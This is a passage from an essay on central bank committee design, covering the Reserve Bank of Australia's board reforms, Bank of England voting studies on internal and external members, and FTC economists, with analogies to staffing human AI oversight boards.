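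The members also had very little time for the job, which took a day or two a month. The board met 11 times a year, for a little under four hours each time, and members received the papers on the Friday before a Tuesday meeting. Outside members mostly had no access to staff below the rank of assistant governor and did not attend the staff's own policy discussions. Between 2016 and 2019, when inflation was low, the papers described the economy at length but generally set out no alternative policies.

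Sometimes the executive left the board out of decisions. In 2020 the bank set a target for the yield on certain government bonds, which kept borrowing costs down. Nobody consulted the board about extending that target in September 2020, or about the choice not to defend it in October 2021. In mid-2021 senior staff had discussed options for dropping the target, but the board never heard about them.

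Members can't contest an option that nobody has shown them, so it would be unfair to call this deference. The bond purchase programme of November 2020 is a better example. The board approved it without a sufficiently detailed analysis of costs and benefits, or of the financial risk, and the reviewers note that members had not asked for either. Experienced company directors would presumably have demanded such figures before approving a large investment at their own firms. Their failure to ask at the RBA suggests that they thought the question belonged to the economists, though they may also have had too little time, if the papers arrived on Friday for a Tuesday meeting.

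Some of the people the reviewers consulted preferred a board of generalists. They valued challenge from non-experts, and business leaders' experience of deciding under uncertainty and up-to-date knowledge of trading conditions. The reviewers replied that the bank already learned about trading conditions through regular conversations with firms. The bank could find out what retailers were seeing without putting a retailer on the board, but it couldn't get an independent vote that way.

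### What a decade without a contrary vote can show

Lowe replied that members did question and challenge him. He was not a neutral witness, because the criticism was partly about how he ran the board, but his claim is consistent with the voting record.

The board's acceptance of a recommendation doesn't necessarily mean that its lay members deferred, partly because the old board did not record individual votes. It decided by what the bank called broad agreement, so a member could argue against an interest rate rise and lose without the record showing it. A governor who expects opposition may also soften a proposal before the meeting, so members can influence a recommendation that the record shows only as accepted. And sometimes members accept a recommendation because it is right.

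The board could also go a decade without defeating a recommendation even if members other than the governor and deputy governor judged independently. Eleven meetings a year produce about 110 recommendations in ten years. If the governor and deputy governor always back their own proposal, at least five of the other seven members must oppose it to defeat it. If each of the seven independently disagrees one time in five, they defeat the proposal at about 0.5% of meetings, and the chance of a decade without a defeat is about 60%. If each disagrees three times in ten, that chance falls to 4%.

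A decade without a defeated recommendation is good evidence against frequent independent disagreement, but it does not rule out a fair amount of it. Members would tend to have doubts at the same difficult meetings, making defeats more likely, so the lack of defeats is somewhat stronger evidence than these figures suggest. Records of individual votes would have been far more informative. If each member had disagreed one time in five, 79% of meetings would have had at least one dissent, meaning a recorded vote against the majority or the staff's recommendation.

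The members' own descriptions of the job are stronger evidence of deference than the votes. A member who thinks her job is to apply the pub test, meaning whether ordinary people would accept a decision, leaves the forecast to somebody else. Lowe and the reviewers could both be right. Members may have questioned him closely about how a decision would look to a shopkeeper or a borrower, while accepting the bank's account of where inflation was going. If so, they deferred on the question where independent judgment mattered most.

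### Who joined the new board

On 1 March 2025 a Monetary Policy Board took over setting interest rates, and a separate governance board took over running the institution. Like the old board, the Monetary Policy Board had three members by right and six from outside. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Past and Present Monetary Policy Board Members* lists the six outside members who began that day as Harper, Carolyn Hewson, Iain Ross, Alison Watkins, Marnie Baker and Renée Fry-McKibbin. AAP's *The women who could soon influence your mortgage* confirms that the first four came from the old board, whose other two outside members, Carol Schwartz and Elana Rubin, moved to the governance board.

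Two thirds of the reformed board's outside members had therefore also sat on the old board. Of the newcomers, Baker had run a regional bank and Fry-McKibbin was an economics professor at the Australian National University. Fry-McKibbin had also been one of the three reviewers who criticized the old board.

More economists followed. Bruce Preston, a macroeconomist at the University of New South Wales, replaced Watkins in March 2026, according to the Australian Treasury's *Appointment to the Reserve Bank Monetary Policy Board* (2026). In September 2026 Melinda Cilento replaced Harper. She had been chief economist of the Business Council of Australia and a commissioner at the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, according to the Treasury's *Appointment to Reserve Bank Monetary Policy Board* (2026). By then three of the six outside members were economists by profession.

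The other three are harder to classify. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Monetary Policy Board* lists a degree in business and accounting for Baker, a master's in economics from Cambridge for Hewson, and a first degree in economics and a doctorate in law for Ross. They count as lay members here because none of them made a career as an economist.

### Split votes without names

The new board publishes its vote counts but not how each member voted. It has split at least four times. In July 2025 it voted 6–3 to leave the cash rate at 3.85%, with the minority wanting a cut. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Board Meeting* (2026) for March record a 5–4 vote to raise the rate from 3.85% to 4.10%. HeadTopics' *RBA raises cash rate to 4.85 per cent, highest since 2008* (2026) reports an 8–1 vote for a further rise in May. In November 2026 the board voted 6–3 for its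 fifth rise of the year, according to The Straits Times' *Australian central bank chief signals pause after split decision on latest rate hike* (2026).

Even without names, the vote totals show the minimum number of outside members who disagreed with the governor. In March, whichever side the governor took, at least four members took the other. Even if two of them were the deputy governor and the Secretary to the Treasury, at least two outside members must have opposed her.

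| Meeting | Decision on the cash rate | Vote | Fewest outside members who disagreed with the governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Held at 3.85% | 6–3 | 1 |
| March 2026 | Raised to 4.10% | 5–4 | 2 |
| May 2026 | Raised to 4.35% | 8–1 | 0 |
| November 2026 | Raised to 4.85% | 6–3 | 1 |

These minimums show that some outside members vote against the governor, but not that a lay member ever has. Harper, Fry-McKibbin and Preston were all on the board in March 2026, and any two of them could account for that month's minimum. The same holds for the other three votes. There were also enough newcomers and members by right to account for every split, so the four members who carried over from the old board may never have dissented. But lay members could also have cast all three dissenting votes in July 2025.

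The figures also measure something different from the reviewers' statistic. The new board's figures count individual members who were outvoted, while the reviewers reported that the old board, as a body, had not voted against the executive's recommendation in at least a decade. If the governor was in the majority each time, the executive still hasn't lost a vote, and a like-for-like comparison would show no change. If the bank publishes the board's papers after five years, as the reviewers recommended, readers will be able to check what the executive proposed before each split vote.

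### What the dissenters disagreed about

A dissenter can disagree with the specialists' reading of the economy, or accept it but prefer to act later. In March 2026 all nine members agreed that the bank would probably need to raise rates soon. Conflict in the Middle East had just pushed up oil prices, and a minority of four wanted to wait until the conflict's effects became clearer. In May only one member opposed a rise. The board's membership had not changed, so at least three of the four had switched to supporting one. Similarly, the rate cut that the minority wanted in July 2025 came at the next meeting, in August.

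The dispute was at least partly about the state of the economy, not just timing. The staff judged that excess demand had increased slightly since February and that the labour market had tightened a little. The minority was less convinced about the labour market, and gave more weight to weak household spending and slower growth in labour costs per unit of output. Although the two sides were only a quarter of a percentage point apart on the cash rate, the minority was directly challenging the staff's reading of the data, which the reviewers had found the old board unable to do.

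The November split was deeper. According to MacroBusiness' *RBA to remain on hold as recession risks build* (2026), the three dissenters warned that Australia might be close to a much sharper downturn, and worried about unemployment if policy became too restrictive. It is too early to know whether they were right. The bank's own forecasts included a similar risk. HeadTopics reports that if consumers cut spending faster than expected, the economy could be a percentage point smaller by the end of 2028 and unemployment could approach 5.5%. The dissenters may have reached their view independently, or they may have read the same papers as the majority and given more weight to the pessimistic scenario.

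Members who vote differently can therefore still rely on the same forecast and share its errors. In August 2026 the bank expected business investment to grow by 4.3% that year, and by November it expected 12%. It also pushed back its forecast for when underlying inflation would return to the middle of the target range, from late 2027 to June 2028. The board had the earlier figures when it voted unanimously in August to hold rates. All the members started from the staff's projection, though the *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Board Meeting* for August show that they discussed the possibility of a larger boom in artificial intelligence and data centres, and that several thought it quite possible that inflation would turn out worse than forecast.

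The August minutes also give Lowe's defence some support. Members differed about the direction of the risks but voted 9–0. If the old board had held the same discussion, an observer looking only for contrary votes would have concluded that nobody had challenged anything.

### Why disagreement became visible

The simplest explanation for the recorded dissent is that the votes are now published. When the board decided by broad agreement, a member who preferred to wait a month had little reason to insist, because her objection would not change the decision and nobody outside would learn of it. A published count lets outsiders see that some members disagreed, which gives those members more reason to hold their position. Publication may instead have only revealed disagreements that had always existed. Both effects would produce the same figures, and there are no earlier votes to compare them with.

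Harder decisions explain some of the timing of the splits. In March 2026, when financial markets put the chance of a rise at 70%, the board split 5–4. In August, when markets saw little prospect of a rise, the vote was unanimous. The board also voted unanimously to hold in November 2025, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Statement by the Monetary Policy Board*, and again in December, a decision that MNI's *RBA Review* (2025) describes as expected. In September 2026 it agreed unanimously on a rise that was also in line with expectations, according to RTTNews' *Australia Hikes Key Rate By 25 Bps* (2026). One would expect this pattern from members who think for themselves and mostly see the same evidence. Yet the old board also faced hard decisions. It had to decide whether to buy government bonds on a large scale in 2020, and people still argue about whether it should have cut rates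 further between 2016 and 2019. Difficulty alone can't explain why nobody saw a split before 2025.

More time may have made outside members less deferential. The board now meets eight times a year, from Monday afternoon into Tuesday. The reviewers wanted outside members to spend about a day a week on the work, attend staff briefings and have a small secretariat of their own. The new schedule, with fewer meetings, began some months before the new board took over. The old board's members might have argued more under it, but the board published no votes, so there is no way to tell.

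Access to staff may not make members more independent. A member who attends the briefings learns which assumptions are weak, but she also hears the staff's view several times before she has to form her own. The reviewers thought the Secretary to the Treasury should stay out of the bank's internal discussions to preserve the independent perspective she had from separate staff and forecasts. The six outside members have no separate forecasts, so they must either rely largely on the bank's staff or form a view with little information.

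The evidence that expertise caused the change is weak for July 2025 and somewhat better afterwards. By July the outside group had gained one professional economist since the old board's last meeting. At least one outside member opposed the governor that month, which could have been the new economist or any of five others. The 5–4 vote came at Preston's first meeting, but that was also the first meeting at which members had to deal with the oil shock. Three of the six meetings from March to November 2026 produced split votes, but by then both the number of economists and the difficulty of the decisions had risen.

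Much of the visible change probably came from publishing the votes, and difficult decisions probably explain when it appeared. Expertise may well have mattered too, but votes without names aren't enough to establish that. If Baker, Hewson and Ross were the three dissenters in both July 2025 and November 2026, the case that expertise mattered would be much weaker.

### A remedy that brings in the same profession

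Australia responded to the complaint that lay members could not contest the economists by appointing more economists to the board. The reviewers had expected more academic expertise, but they did not want a purely academic board. Their proposed list of required skills included business experience, and they said that members from other backgrounds should know enough to make an informed contribution.

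These recruits are external members, but they share the institution's main discipline, economics. Preston was previously a senior adviser at both the RBA and the Treasury. He and Jenny Wilkinson, the Secretary to the Treasury, each have an economics degree from the Australian National University and another degree from Princeton. The governor, Michele Bullock, and her deputy, Andrew Hauser, both have master's degrees from the London School of Economics. The governor also sits on the panel that shortlists external members. Nobody has measured how strongly the members' errors correlate, and economists can disagree strongly. But if shared training produces shared mistakes, the board has gained people who can challenge the staff's argument and may have lost some who would have made different mistakes.

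An AI oversight body whose outsiders stay silent faces the same trade-off. Replacing them with insiders from another institution would probably produce more technical argument, but it would not necessarily raise the effective number of judges. In the earlier nine-member example, another specialist adds little when r is 0.6.

New Zealand has tried giving outside members both knowledge and time. The Australian reviewers rated its Monetary Policy Committee above Australia's board on expertise. They also described a much heavier workload, including several policy meetings and discussions with staff, and eight days of full meetings before every second decision. One committee member is Prasanna Gai, a professor of macroeconomics at the University of Auckland. He will also sit on a new committee for financial stability, according to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Reserve Bank appointments to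 Financial Policy Committee* (2026). Gai had advised the Australian reviewers and recommended that an outside member chair the board, because a chair sets the agenda and frames the discussion. The reviewers acknowledged the point but kept the governor as chair.

New Zealand improved on Australia's old board in both members' time and their knowledge of economics, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. A more recent appointment might. 1News' *New appointment to Reserve Bank's Monetary Policy Committee* (2025) reports that Hayley Gourley, an agribusiness executive with a master's in agricultural economics, joined the committee in October 2025. The old Australian board never had a member from business with that much time to prepare. If she regularly argued against the staff's forecasts, that would suggest that lack of time had done more than lack of economics to keep Australia's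 company directors quiet.

Outsiders could learn that only if they knew how she voted. The Australian reviewers considered publishing names but decided against it because they feared that members would speak less frankly and that lobbyists would pursue them, though they said they knew of no evidence of such lobbying in countries that publish names. The Bank of England publishes its members' votes by name, so researchers can check whether members with different careers vote differently.

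## Do members with different careers vote differently, and better, on central bank committees?

Since 1997 the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee has set British interest rates by majority vote. Five of its nine members are internal, holding executive posts at the Bank. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, appoints the other four from outside the Bank for renewable three-year terms. The Bank has said it wants these external members for thinking and expertise beyond its own.

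*What Do Outside Experts Bring To A Committee?* (Hansen and McMahon, 2010) covers every regular meeting of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee from June 1997 to March 2009. Each month, the Bank's staff briefed the members, who then discussed the economy over two days. The governor spoke last and proposed a rate he thought a majority would accept, and each member either agreed or named a different rate. At least one member dissented at 64% of the 142 meetings. There is no comparable record of votes for the Reserve Bank of Australia's old board.

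The committee is better evidence about outsiders to an institution than about outsiders to a discipline, because most of its external members are economists. The Bank describes every member as an expert in economics and monetary policy. Of the 14 external members who served in those years, six came straight from academic posts. Charles Bean and Stephen Nickell were both economics professors at the London School of Economics, but Bean joined as an internal member and Nickell as an external one. Their nearest equivalent in AI oversight would be a machine-learning professor on a government advisory board, not an accident investigator.

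### How a vote can reveal private information

A member may dissent because she noticed something the others missed, or because she worries less about inflation than they do. Hansen and McMahon built a model to distinguish these two reasons.

In the model, the committee chooses between a lower and a higher interest rate. One of them is right for the state of the economy, which nobody can observe directly. Under the common view, the higher rate is right with probability q. Each member also has private information, whatever she knows or infers beyond the common view. The model represents this information as a signal, s, with a standard deviation of σ and an average of 0 if the lower rate is right and 1 if the higher rate is right. The signal is more informative when σ is smaller, and when σ is very large the member relies almost entirely on the common view.

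She also has what Hansen and McMahon call a philosophy, θ, which determines how sure she must be before she votes for the higher rate. A neutral member, with θ at 0.5, votes for whichever rate is more likely to be right. A "dove", with θ below 0.5, needs stronger evidence to vote for the higher rate, and a "hawk", with θ above 0.5, needs less. A member who combines her signal with the common view correctly votes for the higher rate when:

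s ≥ ½ − σ² × ln[θ/(1 − θ) × q/(1 − q)]

When the common view gives the higher rate a 75% chance of being right, a neutral member whose σ is 1 votes for the lower rate at about 11% of meetings, and one whose σ is 2 does so at about 1%. The same members vote for the higher rate equally often when the common view favours the lower rate by the same margin. Private information therefore leads members to vote against the common view in both directions, while a dove leans towards the lower rate whatever the common view is. This difference allows Hansen and McMahon to estimate σ and θ separately.

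The same distinction would be useful on an AI oversight board. A nuclear engineer who opposes every release because she insists on affirmative safety has a different θ from her colleagues. If she sometimes opposes releases they would allow and sometimes supports releases they would block, she has probably noticed something they haven't.

Hansen and McMahon measured the common view with a Reuters survey in which 30 to 50 economists at financial institutions in London predicted each decision. In one example, the economists gave an average probability of 71.25% to a rise of a quarter of a percentage point and 23.75% to a rise of half a point, so q for the larger rise was 23.75/95, or 0.25.

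External members had an estimated σ of 1.03, compared with 1.72 for internal members, so they departed from the common view more readily. They were also more dovish, with a θ of 0.35 compared with 0.51. The table shows what these estimates imply and gives separate estimates for members in their first year.

| Members | Probability that the common view gives the higher rate | Chance that an internal member votes for it | Chance that an external member votes for it |
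|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 30% | 3% | 15% |
| First year | 70% | 94% | 83% |
| All | 25% | 3% | 3% |
| All | 50% | 53% | 29% |
| All | 75% | 98% | 75% |

In their first year, external members voted against the common view in both directions, as people with private information would. Across their whole time on the committee, their preference for lower rates hides this pattern when the common view favours the lower rate.

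### Whether disagreement is knowledge

Hansen and McMahon stress that external members have different information from internal members, not necessarily more or better information. Internal members may look conventional because they help shape the conventional view. The Bank publishes a quarterly forecast that London's economists read, and many of those economists used to work in central banking. David Blanchflower, an external member who often voted for lower rates than his colleagues, later wrote that the governor, Mervyn King, controlled the hiring and firing of the forecast team, which had to produce results consistent with his views. If this one dissenter's account is right, the forecast partly reflected King's own judgment, even though it looked like the work of many people.

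The way Hansen and McMahon measured the common view also favours their result. The survey asked economists what the committee would do, not what it should do, and some months were missing. To reduce these problems, Hansen and McMahon estimated how the survey's figures had moved with the share of members who voted for the higher rate, then replaced the figures with the ones this estimate predicted. Their main measure of the common view at each meeting therefore depends only on how the committee voted there. Internal members cast five of the nine votes, which pulls the measure towards their position.

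Two of their checks bear on this objection. When they left out each member's own vote, σ was 0.73 for external members and 1.42 for internal ones. When they used the votes of a panel of experts whom *The Times* asked every month what the rate should be, the figures were 0.70 and 1.29, though this check covers only 2002 to 2009. The panel wasn't fully independent, because many of its experts had sat on the real committee or later joined it. Still, the gap is about as large as before, so the measure alone is unlikely to explain it.

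A harder problem is that the model doesn't measure whether votes were right. A member who voted at random would often contradict the common view, and the model would count this as private information. Her errors would correlate only weakly with everyone else's, but they might be large enough to make the panel worse. Hansen and McMahon (2008), in *Delayed Doves*, had already found that external members' votes varied more than internal members' votes. They argued that this variability is undesirable in itself, so it can be justified only if external members choose interest rates more accurately.

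Researchers can't easily judge how accurate members' votes were from later inflation, because the decision itself affects inflation. If the majority raises the rate and inflation then settles at its target, nobody can observe what would have happened at the dissenters' rate. Similarly, if an AI oversight board blocks a system, nobody will learn whether the system would have caused harm.

Two of the same researchers later reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *Preferences or private assessments on a monetary policy committee?* (Hansen, McMahon and Velasco Rivera, 2014) estimated that internal members assess the economy more precisely than external members do. It also found internal members more hawkish, but an earlier version, *How Experts Decide* (Hansen, McMahon and Velasco Rivera, 2013), reported that the difference in hawkishness becomes very small if members vote strategically, meaning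 that they allow for what their colleagues' votes reveal. The 2010 model assumes that members don't vote strategically.

The 2014 finding that external members' assessments were less precise would be unexpected if they had brought mainly useful knowledge. Some of what looked like private information in 2010 may have been noise, or external members may have known different things but less overall. The Bank of England evidence for recruiting outsiders depends heavily on the model used to estimate knowledge from votes, and the same votes can support different answers.

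Hansen and colleagues also found no evidence that the committee gained from external members moderating the preferences of internal ones. They found that committees gain by combining members' separate assessments, but that the gain from each extra member shrinks quickly beyond five. Correlated errors would produce a similar pattern. If the correlation between judges' errors (r) is 0.6, five judges are equivalent to 1.47 independent ones and nine are equivalent to 1.55.

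### The reward for disagreeing

An external member who wants a second term has a reason to look well informed. In the model, well-informed members vote against the common view more often. If the Chancellor prefers to reappoint experts but can't observe expertise directly, a member can improve her chances of reappointment by dissenting more than her own information justifies. This is a career concern, meaning that someone makes a decision partly for its effect on their future job.

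Hansen and McMahon's test uses a change in external members' expectations of reappointment. In January 2000 Willem Buiter, an external member near the end of his term, published a letter to the Chancellor, Gordon Brown, arguing that external members should serve only one term so that they would be independent and be seen as independent. Brown did not reappoint any of the original external members, although they included some of Britain's most prominent macroeconomists. In February 2003 he reappointed Nickell. Between those dates, new external members had little reason to expect a second term.

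During that period, external members in their first year had an estimated σ of 2.70, compared with 0.88 for first-year external members at other times. They mostly followed the common view when dissent couldn't help them get reappointed. Estimates for new internal members did not change significantly in those three years. If the economy had merely become harder to read, new internal members should have followed the common view more closely too.

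This evidence for exaggeration is suggestive but weak. Only five external members were in their first year at any point in the period, and the difference between 2.70 and 0.88 was significant only at the 10% level, though it passed the 5% test in the version that left out each member's own vote. The extra dissent could also reflect real knowledge, if members who hope to stay work harder to form their own view, and the votes are consistent with either explanation.

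Members' careers also seemed to matter. External members from outside universities began with a σ of 1.18, which rose to 1.75 after the first year, while academics stayed close to 1 throughout. Hansen and McMahon suggest that academics depend less on reappointment because they can return to research, and that returning is harder after six years away than after three. They conclude that a committee should consider including external members but must manage their career concerns, for example by limiting them to one term or appointing more academics.

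The prospect of a second term may also have kept external members' votes closer to those of their colleagues. Experienced external members were less dovish when reappointment was likely, and members who more often voted for a higher rate than the committee chose were significantly more likely to be reappointed. The Chancellor may have preferred members who were tough on inflation, or members may have guessed that he did.

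An AI institute that hires an aviation specialist on a renewable contract would create a similar incentive. If her managers hired her for a fresh perspective, she gains by showing one, even on cases where she agrees with the machine-learning specialists. If renewal instead depends on a developer's goodwill, she has more to gain by agreeing.

### Members who moved away from their colleagues

Hansen and McMahon's 2008 study, which covered 122 meetings up to August 2007, found that external members' votes moved away from those of internal members over time. External members hear the Bank's analysis from its staff every month, and if this socialised them, their votes should have moved closer.

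They compared members' votes at the same meeting, which removes the effect of economic conditions. On average, internal members voted for a rate 3.5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher than external members did. After they allowed for age, education and previous career, the gap was 2.8 basis points. Members vote in steps of 25 basis points, so a gap of 2.8 means that an internal member would vote one step higher than a similar external member about 11% of the time.

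Experienced external members accounted for the whole gap. During their first 12 months, external members' average vote was statistically the same as that of internal members. After that, it was about six basis points lower, while the internal members' average did not change. The pattern also appeared, though less strongly, when Hansen and McMahon compared each member's later votes with their earlier ones, so it doesn't depend on the Chancellor having reappointed the doves.

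Hansen and McMahon found the divergence between internal and external members puzzling, because people who share a goal and see the same evidence should not drift apart if they begin in agreement. In their model, members also hear one another's readings of the economy and learn how far to trust them. Even a new member who lacks confidence has no reason to diverge later, since her best choice from the start is to give more weight to colleagues who know more. They concluded that at least one group was not voting as the government wanted, but they could not tell which. External members may have become too relaxed about inflation, or internal members too rigid.

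In the 2010 estimates, first-year external members already contradicted the common view more often than internal members did, which counts against the idea that new external members keep quiet until they feel secure. Their contrary votes went in both directions, so they cancelled out in the average. The change with experience was in their philosophy, with θ falling from 0.49 to 0.29.

Hansen and McMahon reached different conclusions in 2008 and 2010 about whether career concerns affected the drift. In 2008 they found the same drift among academics and non-academics, and among members who could and could not expect reappointment. In 2010 they found that academics became more dovish than non-academics did, though only at the 10% significance level, and that the dovishness of experienced members depended on their chance of reappointment. Both studies rule out simple socialisation into the Bank's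 view of interest rates, at least on average, but not subtler kinds, such as external members coming to accept the same forecast and the same list of relevant questions.

### Position or profession

If external members vote differently, the reason might be their earlier careers or their position on the committee. Six of the internal members in the 2010 study provide a partial test because they had not worked for the Bank before joining the committee, but then took executive posts there, as career officials did. Neither their σ nor their θ differed significantly from those of the career officials.

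One explanation is that the Bank's executive posts go to outsiders who already resemble central bankers. In that case, only outsiders with different backgrounds bring anything new. Another is that managing the staff who prepare the committee's analysis makes members reluctant to contradict it. The 2008 study supports the second explanation, because differences between internal and external members remained after Hansen and McMahon allowed for education and career. They concluded that the management responsibilities and career prospects the Bank gave a member mattered more than whether she came from outside it.

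Besley, Meads and Surico (2007), in *Insiders versus Outsiders in Monetary Policy-Making*, found that neither position nor career made much difference to how members voted. Besley was an external member at the time, and the Bank's research unit for external members published the paper. For each of the 19 members who had served at least two years, the researchers estimated a rule relating the member's vote to their previous vote and to the Bank's forecasts of inflation two years ahead and the output gap one year ahead. The output gap is the difference between what the economy produces and what it could produce without pushing up inflation.

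The members' rules differed, particularly in the level of interest rate each seemed to prefer. But members responded to the inflation forecast in much the same way whether or not they were internal, academics or former Treasury staff. The differences between these groups were in how academics responded to the output gap and in the level of interest rate that former Treasury staff preferred.

Besley and colleagues assumed that all members accepted the Bank's forecasts. Their method can show that two members responded alike to a forecast, but not whether either privately believed it. If everyone accepted the forecast, they would all have shared its errors, as could happen on Australia's board. In the same way, members of a panel judging AI might come from several professions and weigh the developer's test results sensibly, but never ask whether the tests were sound.

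Eijffinger, Mahieu and Raes (2013), in *Inferring Hawks and Doves from Voting Records*, instead examined how widely members were spread on a line from dove to hawk. They placed 29 members on this line using the 1,038 votes those members cast in contested decisions between June 1997 and February 2013. A member who voted for the higher rate when most colleagues did not would be far towards the hawkish end. The positions predicted about 92% of the votes correctly, compared with 54% for a simple guess based on the overall share of votes for the higher rate. The 92% figure slightly overstates the method's success, because the method also estimated two numbers for each decision to fit how the members divided.

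The typical internal member and the typical external member had similar policy preferences, but nearly all the members at the extremes were external. Blanchflower and Sushil Wadhwani were strong doves, while Andrew Sentance and Besley were clear hawks. When Eijffinger and colleagues grouped members by career, the middle members of the groups also had similar preferences, except that people from industry outside finance were more hawkish. The groups differed much more in how widely their members' preferences were spread. Academics' preferences were more widely spread than those of people who had worked at a central bank, with a probability above 99%. People from industry varied the most, though very few of them served. Former central bankers varied little, which Eijffinger and colleagues took to suggest an organisational consensus.

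This is the best evidence from the Bank of England that the range of members' views is associated with their careers, and it fits the case for mixed panels. But most academics were external members, so we can't tell from it whether their careers or their external positions caused the spread. The groups also overlap, since a professor who had once worked at the Bank counted in both.

Members can be spread widely along this line and still make correlated errors. If a member always wants a rate slightly above everyone else's, the rate they prefer may rise and fall with the others' from meeting to meeting, like the estimates of the colleague in the earlier example who always added five hours to the insider's. Fixed positions account for most contested votes, so much of the disagreement at the Bank may have been of this kind.

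Comparisons between these groups can also depend on who was serving, because two members with strong views can change the average of a group of only 14. Eijffinger and colleagues point out that an earlier study found internal members more hawkish partly because its data ended in 2005, before Besley and Sentance joined.

### Who wins the vote

Even external members with good private information may not affect the decision. In *The Policy Choices and Reaction Functions of Bank of England MPC Members* (2009), Harris and Spencer reported that members from inside the Bank choose higher rates than external members, are more likely to vote as a bloc, and are on the winning side more often. They also found that the two groups react differently to forecasts of inflation and output, contrary to Besley and colleagues. They argued that the committee's design is biased towards internal members' choices.

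The committee's composition makes this almost inevitable. The five internal members always win if they vote together, like the bloc of six insiders in the earlier example, so the external members can win only if at least one internal member votes with them.

Part of the internal members' success is less meaningful than it looks. According to the 2008 study, Edward George, governor until 2003, always voted with the majority, whatever his initial position. His votes count as wins for an internal member even at meetings where external members had changed his mind. If that happened often, the voting record understates the external members' influence, which would be greatest when discussion ended in agreement. George's habit also makes internal members look closer to the common view than they may have been.

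Dissenters can also have an effect even when they are outvoted. Hansen and McMahon cite Petra Gerlach-Kristen's finding that financial markets react to published dissents, because a vote for a lower rate leads investors to expect lower rates in future. An AI oversight board that published dissents might influence developers or investors in a similar way, though no one has tested this.

### Inflation and output

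Researchers have tried to test whether boards with varied careers make better decisions, a separate question from whether their members disagree, by comparing countries. In *On the Performance of Monetary Policy Committees*, Farvaque, Stanek and Vigeant (2013) collected the careers of all 194 people who set interest rates between 1999 and 2010 at nine central banks, including the Bank of England, the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the Reserve Bank of Australia.

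They judged a committee by how steady inflation and economic growth were in its economy. For each central bank in each quarter, they estimated how much both were likely to fluctuate. They then found the best combinations that any bank in the sample had achieved and measured how far short of these the others fell. Suppose a mix of the best performers kept both inflation and growth 1.5 times as steady as one bank did. That bank would score 1.5, and a bank that matched the best would score 1. The advantage is that nobody has to decide in advance how much steady inflation matters compared with steady growth.

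Farvaque and colleagues then compared these scores with the committees' membership. Committees did better when more of their members came from academia, central banking or the financial sector. The other categories were government, business outside finance, and a small group made up mainly of politicians. Company directors like those on Australia's old board would usually fall into one of these less successful categories. Larger committees also did better, except during the financial crisis. Farvaque and colleagues concluded that members from the financial sector had "missed an occasion to reveal their expertise" during the crisis, when they might have been expected to be most useful.

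This is mild evidence for mixing careers within a profession, but it doesn't support recruiting from outside it. About 90% of the 194 people had degrees in economics, so the comparison is mostly between economists from universities and economists from banks or ministries. The scores also reflect everything that affects stability, not only the committee's decisions. An oil exporter and an oil importer would face different shocks, so their central banks would receive different scores even if they were equally wise.

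Farvaque and colleagues also describe earlier studies. Göhlmann and Vaubel (2007) found that central bankers' occupations mattered more than their education. This suggests that someone with a computer science degree who spent 20 years in airline safety may have more in common with other safety specialists than with machine-learning researchers. Farvaque, Hammadou and Stanek (2011) studied central bankers in wealthy countries and found that academic and private-sector careers were influential on committees with an explicit inflation target, while public-sector careers mattered on committees without one. The value of a background may therefore depend on the committee's task. A board that decides whether an AI system meets a written risk limit could benefit from different members than a board that sets the limit.

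Another study they cite found that inflation strays further from its trend in countries whose committees have fewer than five members, but that adding members beyond five brings no improvement. Hansen and colleagues reached a similar figure from votes within a single committee. The agreement may be a coincidence, and neither result shows that five is the right size for an AI panel.

### Why the comparisons can't settle it

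Governments do not choose central bankers at random, which weakens all these studies. The choice often depends on the conditions that the researchers want to explain. A government struggling with inflation might appoint a career central banker to reassure investors. If inflation stayed high for another year, a researcher would find that career central bankers are associated with high inflation. A government with a stable economy can more safely experiment with professors, who would then appear to have caused the stability.

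Comparing countries doesn't remove this problem, because their appointment practices differ as much as their economies do. According to Farvaque and colleagues, some countries require their boards to include people active in business, as Australia did, while others take a general requirement for known specialists as a reason to appoint mainly professors. The study covers 194 careers but only nine central banks, so it has far fewer than 194 independent comparisons, and anything else that distinguishes the countries that favour professors could produce the same result.

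Studies of a single committee avoid differences between countries, but not the problem of selection. The Chancellor decides who joins the Bank of England's committee and who stays. Nickell and Kate Barker, who were both reappointed, cast 166 of the 550 external votes in the 2010 study. If the Chancellor had preferred different people, the average external member might have voted quite differently. Buiter's letter helps answer questions about reappointment because it changed members' prospects for reasons unrelated to the economy, but the members who joined after it were different people from those who had joined before.

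Governments could make the effect of careers easier to measure by choosing at random among equally qualified candidates, but they have little reason to do so. The Federal Reserve's voting rotation comes closer to a natural experiment. Presidents of the regional reserve banks take turns voting on its interest-rate committee, so at least four voting members change every January. Because the turns follow a timetable, the mix of careers among voters changes for reasons unrelated to that year's inflation. This would be a good way to study the effect of careers, but not of independence from the institution, because every voter works for the Federal Reserve.

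Anyone who studies AI institutes will probably face the same problem. An institute is most likely to hire an accident investigator just after an accident, when it is also rewriting its procedures and receiving more money. If its judgments then improve, the cause may be the investigator or something else that changed at the same time. A researcher would learn more from an institute that approved several such posts at once, could not fill them all immediately, and drew lots to decide which teams got a specialist first.

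## What happened when regulators hired a second profession?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, is a closer comparison than the Bank of England, where most external members were economists, like the staff who briefed them. The FTC's economists work among a much larger number of lawyers, who investigate companies and take them to court. A small group of commissioners decides which cases to bring. An economist there is in roughly the position an accident investigator would have in an AI institute.

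### Economists in an agency run by lawyers

In 1955 the FTC's chairman followed a management consultancy's advice and put the 14 economists who worked on mergers, half of the total, under the lawyers who ran merger investigations. In mid-1961 a new chief economist, Willard Mueller, brought them back into a single economics bureau. According to Pautler's *A History of the FTC's Bureau of Economics* (2015), economists had little influence during those years, and Mueller recalled that they had chafed at working for lawyers. Pautler was an economist at the bureau from 1978 to 2014, so he isn't neutral.

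He gives two reasons why the arrangement weakened the economists. An economist who reports to the lead lawyer on a case will tend to express that lawyer's view, and her skills as an economist will decline over the years. Lawyers might get technical help more easily, but the commissioners would lose the one group that could tell them a case was a bad idea.

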